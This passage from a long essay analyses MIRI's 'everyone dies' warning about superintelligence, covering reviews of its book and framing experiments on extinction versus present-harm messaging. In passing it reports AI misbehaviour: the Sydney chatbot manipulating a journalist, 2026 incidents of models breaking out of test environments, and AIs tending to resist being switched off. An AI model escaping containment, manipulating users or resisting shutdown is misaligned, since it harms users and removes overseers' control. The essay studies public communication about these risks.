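But MIRI has asked people to take it literally, so it loses some of the allowance usually given to slogans. A writer who joined its communications team wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, "We need our words to be understood to mean what they say." MIRI cannot also defend the phrase by saying that nobody takes "everyone" literally.

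A slogan gives no reasons, so people learn little from it beyond what the speaker believes. A sensible test of its honesty is whether the speaker would drop it after a change of mind. There is slight evidence that people at MIRI would. When a reader objected to an exaggeration in *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, someone who appears to have helped write it agreed that this was a particularly bad place to exaggerate and leaned towards rewriting it. But the objection was about how suddenly superhuman AI would arrive, not whether anyone would survive it.

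A book has much more room for nuance, but in 2024 MIRI planned to keep the nuance out of its popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and put it in a detailed online reference. The onion test allows this if the reference doesn't contradict the book, and so far it doesn't. The book's website gives more arguments for the same conclusion.

The plan does worse on the intention to inform. Many people who read a book never look at its website, and they most need to know why some researchers who also fear a takeover expect survivors. A page or two on this would not confuse anyone who had read several chapters on alignment.

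A briefing for policymakers can probably omit the strange scenarios in which people survive, such as those involving aliens or brain scans. One commenter thought that the average policymaker would not find this deceitful, unless the conversation had gone on for hours and the policymaker had asked about such scenarios. Another said that most policymakers see little difference between 99% of people dying and 100%, but doubted that "kills literally everyone" conveys the main point, since it leaves out that AIs would take over first.

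However, the phrase is little help to an official who has to choose between policies. The official needs separate estimates for takeover and for extinction given takeover, and needs to know that other worried researchers put the second much lower, which would take about a minute to explain.

Two of MIRI's other beliefs matter more to an official's decision than alien buyers do. Duleba called its policy proposals "an incredible longshot" in the comments, and when someone complained that the strategy should have made this clear, she agreed that she could have repeated it there. MIRI also says in a footnote to the strategy that it wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, once people know how to do it safely, and that never doing so would be tragic. An official who backed a worldwide shutdown and learned either of these things only afterwards would have good reason to feel misled.

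## What the message does to its advocates' credibility

Saying "everyone dies" can change how much people trust the speaker as well as how much they fear AI. An official who felt misled by MIRI would probably be slower to believe it next time, while one who appreciated its frankness might be quicker. Someone can also leave a talk more worried about AI but convinced that the speaker exaggerates.

People who argue about how the message affects its advocates' credibility usually describe effects that sound plausible but seldom say how to test for them. These are the main effects they describe, with the kind of evidence that would support each.

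| Possible effect | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Critics refute "everyone" and dismiss the rest of the warning with it | Hostile reviews that attack the word and ignore the case for takeover |
| Allies keep their distance | Worried researchers who won't recommend the book or work with MIRI |
| People remember failed predictions | Listeners who trust a speaker less after a forecast fails |
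| The group becomes known as a doomsday sect | Coverage that begins to use such labels after the slogan appears, and readers who then discount the group |
| Listeners reward candour | Higher ratings for honesty than the same speaker gets with a hedged message |
| Listeners trust a consistent position | People who give that consistency as a reason for believing the speaker |
| An extreme position makes moderate ones look reasonable | More support for a moderate proposal among people who have just heard the extreme one |

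### What hostile critics attacked

Reason's hostile reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly objects to things other than the word "everyone", which suggests that the word isn't the book's weak point. The reviewer does call the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that lacks extraordinary evidence, but the main objections are that predicting the world is different from steering it, that markets and societies would constrain even a superintelligence, and that the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want is "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". A book that warned only of losing control would have met nearly all the same objections, because an AI that can't steer anything can't take over either.

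The authors' certainty hurt their credibility with this reviewer, though the reviewer disliked their policies anyway. They describe their conclusion as an "easy call", and the review ends by arguing that readers should doubt the judgment of people who dismiss alternatives so easily.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, attacked the title. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his view that things are "not nearly as worrying as the authors would have you believe". But Marcus also listed eight points of agreement with the book, including that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should be more concerned. He rejected the strongest claim and accepted most of the others, the opposite of what the theory predicts. However, he was already worried about AI, and a reader with no settled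 view might be less careful to separate the claims.

The title can also put people off before they reach the argument. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, calls it hyperbolic almost at once, and mentions that the book wasn't on his list even though he had spent a year reading about AI from both sides. Many people will see the title without seeing the authors' denial that it is hyperbole.

### Why people rejected a milder statement

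Many people rejected even the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction as a priority. That year, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, and 342 disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations into themes, counting some answers under more than one.

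The most common objection, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people thought it absurd to compare AI with nuclear war or a pandemic, and others brought up climate change. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Only 3%, or about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction.

The 23% who rejected extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Some of them had other fears about AI. One thought the risk of extinction "overblown" but worried about governments using the technology against their own people. A message that left out extinction might have kept such people listening. Rethink Priorities suggested that naming a more severe outcome could make a warning less plausible, but it did not test this by showing anyone a version without the word "extinction".

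Changing "extinction" to "losing control" would do little to persuade the larger group who ranked other problems higher. People aren't always good at explaining why they disagree with something, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged, and the sample wasn't representative of the country. The answers are best read as a record of opinion in 2023, when the respondents' experience of AI was Siri and the first version of ChatGPT.

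### What specialists find convincing

Specialists are more likely than the public to notice an exaggeration. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 specialists, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth or so must have agreed with both. An overstated slogan would probably damage its advocates' credibility most with this group, who accept that there is a problem and already suspect that others exaggerate it.

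Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
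- a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither general intelligence nor existential risk, as a comparison.

Participants then rated how plausible and convincing they found the reading. Russell's text did best, and Field concludes that specialists generally received expert-backed arguments better than alarmist ones. But the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text. The texts also changed hardly anyone's mind about the risks.

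Even a clear win for Russell would be hard to interpret, because his text differed from Aschenbrenner's in argument and author reputation as well as tone. None of the four texts came from MIRI or contained the claim that everyone would die. One participant did react as MIRI's critics fear, complaining that the reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but this is only one comment.

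Field suspects that specialists doubt the danger mainly because they don't know the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Specialists who knew the idea better were less inclined to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the idea. If Field is right, advocates would gain more credibility with specialists by explaining their arguments better than by softening their tone.

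Newcomers and self-described experts also reacted differently to a talk that Soares gave about the book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the talk. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it.

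Two people are too few to show that the talk put experts off. Experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments that Greg Kestin, the moderator, raised. The result for newcomers is firmer and suggests they did not dismiss Soares as a crank, although nobody asked the audience whether they trusted him. The newcomers had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares helped to write the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so anyone who left in disgust would be missing from the results.

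### Allies with reservations

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier says she is seriously worried about superintelligence, but she still tells newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead of the book.

Collier mentions that safety advocates disagree more about extinction than about takeover, but her main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't change their minds. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would build AIs by hand, and he expected an AI's values to warp as it rapidly improved itself. Companies now grow AIs by training them, largely on human writing, and Yudkowsky and Soares give this in their book as a reason to expect alien values. Collier objects that their conclusion has stayed the same even though nearly everything about the technology has changed.

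She also thinks the book uses evidence selectively. It cites Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, without mentioning that developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

The advocates' consistency has lost them trust, though consistency is supposed to earn it. A position that has survived twenty years of new evidence deserves more confidence, but outsiders can't easily tell it from one that no evidence could change. Yudkowsky has changed his mind on at least one important point. He doubted that neural networks would amount to much and later admitted his mistake. Collier gives him credit for this, but the change didn't alter Yudkowsky's forecast.

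Collier says the book's near-certainty depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human level to far above it. Mowshowitz, who admires the book, thinks she misread it, and replies that the AI in its story makes no such leap. Yudkowsky told her much the same. She was unpersuaded, because she thinks gradual progress should give people more than one chance to solve the problem.

Collier describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within AI safety. She attributes this to MIRI's belief that the rest of the field is deluded, and to its proposals, such as making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 chips without international monitoring. Those disagreements would remain under a gentler title, so the isolation is weak evidence that the title drives allies away.

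Most of the other worried reviewers recommended the book while disagreeing with part of it. Peter Wildeford found its claims overconfident but called it "a much-needed missing piece". Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, thought the first two parts were the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience but would tell people to skip the third. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz said he would add "probably" before "dies".

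Authors can lose credibility by arguing vaguely as easily as by overstating their case, and some of the disappointment with the book had nothing to do with extinction. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, came from someone who had been excited about the book but didn't find the clear account they had hoped for of how modern AI works and why experts are afraid of it.

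Mowshowitz suspects that many critics attacked the book because they feared for their own respectability, and advises them to "take a long, hard look in the mirror". He agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but thinks people should say what they believe. In The Argument, Piper similarly wrote that all that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. That is a good rule for a reviewer with time to study the claim, but most people will never study it and have to decide partly on whether Yudkowsky and Soares seem trustworthy.

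### Predictions with dates and without

The claim in the book's title is unusually hard to disprove. It sets no deadline, and it can be proved wrong only if somebody builds a superintelligence and people survive. Forecasts of when such systems will arrive are much easier to disprove, and the public often hears both from the same people.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the much-hyped GPT-5, which disappointed many users. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said events had effectively disproved the idea that human-level AI was imminent. Russell answered that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence", and several others said they were relieved to have more time.

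Sacks's verdict looks weaker after the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of test environments. Sacks and Krishnan's criticism is also poor evidence that advocates lose their audience when a prediction fails, because both men already opposed the people they were criticising. It does show how readily opponents treat a forecast about timing as the whole argument.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears that years of announcing that human-level AI is near will leave nobody listening when it arrives, as with the boy who cried wolf. He is again objecting to claims about timing. The villagers in the fable stop coming because they have twice found no wolf, but nobody has yet been able to check whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

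*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025. Its author, who had preordered the book, admits to not knowing how to define that precisely. But if advocates agreed in advance on what would change their minds, they would have a good answer to Collier, whatever happened in 2028.

### The doomsday label

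Journalists have used religious and apocalyptic language about Yudkowsky. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". It also traced Yudkowsky's influence, through his Harry Potter fan fiction, to an executive central to Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business and to an activist known as Ziz. It described Ziz's group as an extremist cult and mentioned accusations that the group led to several murders and suicides.

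None of this came from the book's title, since Yudkowsky's fan fiction and the movement that grew up around his writing existed long before it. A hostile reviewer could have made the same connections if the title had been milder. "Everyone dies" may still make the comparison with a sect feel more apt. To find out, someone would have to compare how the press described MIRI before and after it adopted the message, and check whether those descriptions changed what readers believed.

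The same Spectator review begins by saying that you can safely ignore most people who scream that the sky is falling, but that Yudkowsky is "not most people", because he took superintelligence seriously before almost anyone else. A month before the book appeared, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, described the industry's apocalyptic voices as both more panicked and "harder to dismiss". So journalists can mock these people as doomsayers and still take them more seriously than before.

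Hinton told Obsolete's interviewer that the biggest change in recent years was that people who are hard to dismiss now say AI is dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. If he is right, who delivers the warning may matter more than how strongly they word it. That would also fit the slight preference for Russell in Field's survey.

### Sales, endorsements and politics

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* evidently didn't stop people from buying the book. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. The lists rank books by sales but don't give the number of copies sold, and people buy books they disagree with. Early ratings were high, including 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon, but they came from people who had chosen to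 read it.

Reviewers outside the AI world were often respectful. According to the publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, both the New Yorker and the Guardian listed it among the best books of 2025. The Guardian had earlier called Yudkowsky one of the tech world's "most influential doomsayers". Penguin also quotes The Times, whose reviewer thought the pair made "a credible case for not being mad" but hoped they were mad anyway. Publishers choose favorable quotes, but this reaction is close to the one MIRI's bluntness was meant to produce, in which a reader who starts out thinking the claim is crazy ends up less sure.

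Like Bernanke, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Suzanne Spaulding, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, praised the book without repeating its thesis. Schneier recommended it as an account of "the very real risks of AI", and Spaulding said that Yudkowsky and Soares raise "an incredibly serious issue". Both let their names appear under a title that many advisers would have called toxic, but they chose words that would suit a much more moderate book.

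This fits the idea that an extreme claim makes room for milder ones. Mowshowitz reports a similar argument from Raymond Arnold, who defended the title on LessWrong by arguing that eye-catching claims start a conversation in which others can say they reject the full claim but accept a related one. Mowshowitz adds that abolitionists won by demanding what most people had considered unthinkable, and concedes that Communists and Fascists sometimes did too. These examples are weak evidence, because people remember the extreme demands that succeeded and forget the far greater number that failed. Opponents can also use an extreme group to discredit everyone with similar views, as Sacks did when he dismissed "the Doomer narratives" all at once.

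MIRI's demands may not seem extreme to ordinary Americans. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If those figures are roughly right, moderate proposals may not need an extreme one beside them to look reasonable to voters.

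Politicians have since taken up similar demands. *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) describes a letter that Senator Bernie Sanders sent to the heads of three leading AI companies in August 2026, asking them to pause development and to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". In the passages quoted, Sanders warns of "potentially cataclysmic results" and disaster, but the danger he names is loss of control. He pointed to almost daily news of companies losing control of their AI, so the letter is better evidence that those incidents influenced him than that the book did. It also shows that a politician can make a demand close to MIRI's without using MIRI's slogan.

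### Trust in the speaker

The closest thing to a direct measure of trust comes from surveys about AI scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a study by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Respondents trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences.

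The public seems to distrust AI scientists for much the same reason that MIRI does, which could help people who warn about AI. It could also hurt them, because many of the best known, including Hinton and Bengio, are AI scientists themselves. The survey covered the profession as a whole, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Climate scientists have issued alarming forecasts for decades, and the public still views them more favorably than AI scientists. That is slightly encouraging for people with grim forecasts about AI. But climate scientists usually give ranges and can point to earlier forecasts that came true, so their standing doesn't show that the public would keep trusting people who forecast certain death.

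No published study appears to have measured whether "everyone dies" makes people trust an advocate more or less. Nearly all the direct evidence is anecdotal, drawn from reviews, endorsements and remarks by people who mostly had firm views already. These include examples of almost every effect in the table, but they don't show how common any of the effects is.

A fairly simple experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same speaker saying either that a superintelligence would kill everyone or that it would probably take over and might kill billions. Each group would rate the speaker's honesty and competence. The speaker would then make a second, unrelated claim, perhaps about poor security at AI companies, and the researchers would compare how many people in each group believed it. They could ask again a few months later to see whether any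 difference lasted. They could also include specialists and legislative staff as well as the public, to see whether the difference appeared among the people MIRI most needs to convince.

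## Experiments comparing extinction with present harms

In experiments on a related question, researchers have tested whether people respond more to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity or to warnings about present harms. Present harms are damage that AI does now or soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, fraud and bias.

The answer matters to some people who work on present harms because they think talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. It also matters to some campaigners who fear extinction, because they think such talk doesn't interest the public. The two groups can't both be entirely right, because a warning that people ignore won't distract them from anything.

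### How a framing experiment works

A framing experiment randomly assigns people to groups, gives the groups different descriptions of an issue, and then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment should give the groups much the same mix of politics, education and opinions about technology, so any sizeable difference in their answers probably comes from what they read. Usually there is also a control group, which reads nothing or something irrelevant, to show what people would have said anyway.

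The effect is the difference between two averages. If the control group rates a danger at 3.0 on a five-point scale and people who read an alarming article rate it at 3.3, the article had an effect of 0.3 points.

The results depend a lot on whether researchers ask about concern, support for a policy or willingness to act, because a message can raise one without raising the others. Someone can become more worried about AI without supporting a new law, perhaps because he doubts that laws would help. Someone else can support the law and never write to a politician about it. Concern is the easiest to measure, and action is the hardest because most surveys can record only what people say they would do.

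An early experiment on 1,200 Americans found this kind of split. It compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe for humanity) with a control condition. Fearful appeals raised people's estimates of the danger most, but hopeful appeals raised support for regulation most, partly because they made people more confident that regulation would work. A campaigner who wanted regulation but measured only how dangerous people thought AI was would therefore have chosen the fearful appeal over the more effective hopeful one. Fearful appeals had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

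All of these appeals were about the same danger, so the experiment compared their tones. It can't show whether a message about jobs or children would have done better than any of them.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

The main test of the distraction theory is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

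One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read five headlines about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read the same kind of prose.

Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

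Participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
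| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just misses |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column corrects for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually take a result seriously if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so about three or four would have passed that test by luck even if the headlines had no effect on anything. The correction therefore sets a stricter standard.

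The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by about a quarter of a point, or about 6% of the scale's range, which is modest but respectable for five headlines. Ratings of present harms mostly rose slightly or did not change.

The one exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. People who had read about existential threats thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction theory predicts. After correction, the probability of a result that large by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% threshold. But the larger Study 3 found a slight rise instead. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so headlines like these distract people little, if at all.

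Study 3 comes fairly close to showing that there is no effect, which is stronger than failing to find one. Its published figures imply, with 95% confidence, that the headlines did not lower ratings of present harms by more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales.

People in every group also thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is surprising because existential harms could include everyone's death. Perhaps participants didn't picture extinction very clearly, or perhaps a scale that stops at ten leaves no room to rate extinction higher than mass unemployment.

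Hoes seems to sympathise with people who worry about present harms. Announcing the result, she wrote that the public consistently puts current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from someone who takes existential risk seriously, objects strongly to that phrase, but adds that any bias Hoes had would have pushed her towards the opposite finding. It also claims more broadly that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. The rise of 0.18 points in Study 1 fits that claim, but Study 3 found only weak support for it.

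Hoes's wording was more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems.

The caution is sensible, because people in a survey can give high ratings to bias, job losses and extinction without having to choose among them. But a legislature has time for only a few bills a year, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI policies, but the article's main text gives no results for either.

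*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, treats the experimental finding as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers this wider version of the distraction theory, including the charge that political leaders now focus on future AI at the expense of current problems. It finds the charge largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while people have talked more about existential risk. This trend is weaker evidence than an experiment, since nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the increased talk of existential risk.

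### Which warnings people choose

A campaigner who accepted all this might still avoid talking about extinction, because a warning that does no harm can still be useless. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the public will not mobilise around extinction and that campaigners should start with jobs and children.

An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length, and the results were weighted by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

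Respondents saw four messages at a time, chosen at random from the 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times on average. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, it prevents people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which scored the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk ranked last.

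The ranking varied somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, people aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality, and Trump voters were among those most receptive to messages about weapons. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore overstate their results when their summary calls it the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

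"Best" here means that people picked a message over the others on the screen. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't ask anyone to do either and count how many did. They also had no control group, so the test can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind.

MaxDiff scores are relative. A score of zero means that people chose a message as most compelling about as often as they chose it as least compelling. Respondents had to choose one of each on every screen, so some messages would score below zero even if respondents found all 18 very persuasive. Existential risk came last, but the scores can't establish whether respondents found it persuasive.

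Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," sharply lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. One badly chosen message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

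Their focus groups also suggest that a compelling message may not make people act. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw the threat to them as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public. Three of the four work for organisations that try to shape opinion or policy on AI and other issues. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get people to act on AI risk, and Emslie works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The fourth works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they have no obvious reason to want existential risk to do badly in the test. But they present the test as validating a conclusion they had already drawn from psychology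 and opinion polls, and researchers in that position may be slow to notice problems with the result.

### Why people might avoid thoughts of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction performed poorly. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the information or holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention but then provoke most of them into rejecting it.

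They also point out that people badly underestimate exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, a ruler agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square and twice as much for each square after that, without realising that he has promised more rice than exists. Someone who makes the same mistake will find it hard to believe that AI could go from useful to uncontrollable in a few years.

Their remaining explanation is that people engage most with information they can relate to their own lives. Most people have worried about losing a job or protecting a child, but no one has lived through an AI takeover, and the closest reference many people have is *The Terminator*.

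Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Some of their own evidence counts against the idea that reminders of death are what put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though they presumably reminded people of death too. In their internet search data, the AI story that attracted the most public interest was about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

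In the experiment on fearful and hopeful appeals, people who read a fearful appeal were more inclined than the control group to look for information about AI's risks and to discuss them. This also fits poorly with the explanation that people defend themselves by shutting out thoughts of extinction, since frightening them about it should then have made them avoid the subject.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is another awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues, who themselves cite it as having mobilised the public. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it explains the film's effect entirely by familiarity. If people will face the thought of mass death once they can picture it, they aren't avoiding the thought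 of death as such.

Difficulty understanding exponential growth may make people doubt that AI will become dangerous soon. It is less relevant to the slogan "everyone dies", which has no date and doesn't require believing that AI will improve quickly.

The most plausible of the three explanations seems to be that people find it hard to relate to an AI takeover. "Everyone dies" includes the listener and the listener's children, but it gives people nobody in particular to imagine. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. So a story about a future danger can be more compelling than stories about real events if it has an identifiable victim, which suggests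 that extinction messages may do badly partly because of how people usually write them.

### What made Britons willing to act

In the experiment that comes closest to measuring action, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, published the preregistered trial in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who had recently become interested in AI safety, gives scores for four of the harms on an index of willingness to act.

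| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental damage scored 100, the highest of any harm in the trial, and extinction scored 14, the lowest. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act on extinction, and the gap in actual willingness could be much smaller than the gap in scores.

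By the end of the trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a better measure than a stated intention because it is an action, even if it takes only a few seconds. But the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

Finding such a difference would also take many participants. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab's director described an earlier plan for the research with eight conditions. If the final trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in the signature rate between two groups would be hard to distinguish from chance.

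Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also readier to act against harm that had already begun, and on behalf of others they felt responsible for. This may explain why damage to the environment did so well, because a data centre that drains the local water supply is in a known place and has an owner people can be angry with. But anger may not cause people to act, since those already inclined to campaign against AI companies may simply get angrier when they read about them.

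In the earlier American experiment, fear contributed most to support for a pause, but in Britain it didn't predict whether people would act. Both results could be correct, because frightened people may want the government to step in but feel there is nothing useful they can do themselves.

Social Change Lab's findings depend heavily on which outcome is measured. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on a London protest, mentions new Social Change Lab research in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This was apparently the same trial, so the harm that alarmed people most was not the one they were most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) overlooks this distinction and infers that weapons are the issue most likely to cause protests because they cause the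 greatest concern.

The post's author also argues that people's behaviour outside the trial matches the scores. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, held its biggest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developers lost the project.

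The comparison is unfair because marching through London takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a moment. The march also wasn't purely about extinction. PauseAI organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's reporter met illustrators worried about their livelihoods and many people worried about data centres. PauseAI's previous London protest had drawn only a few dozen people. The growth may show that a wider range of complaints brings out more people, which would support the author's conclusion, but turnout at this march is weak evidence of how well a message about extinction works by itself.

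The post may not be a reliable account of other people's research. Its author credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that people need a hero or a victim to root for, but their explanation was about relating information to oneself.

Social Change Lab, like the Seismic Foundation, wants people to act on AI. In its funding request, it promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". In an opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it called for "credible, passionate people" who could describe AI's threats in human terms. An organisation with these aims has a strong interest in learning which message works. But its founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its staff know environmental issues well from studying climate protests, so it may also find it easier to believe that the environmental message works best.

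### Why the results seem to conflict

Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe raised concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab found that extinction did worst. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because how much people care about a danger is different from how much a message changes their minds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people worry about AI taking jobs and 30% worry about AI causing extinction. A message about jobs raises the first figure to 72%, and a message about extinction raises the second to 40%. The extinction message persuades five times as many people, even though jobs are still the bigger worry and most people would probably pick the jobs message as more compelling.

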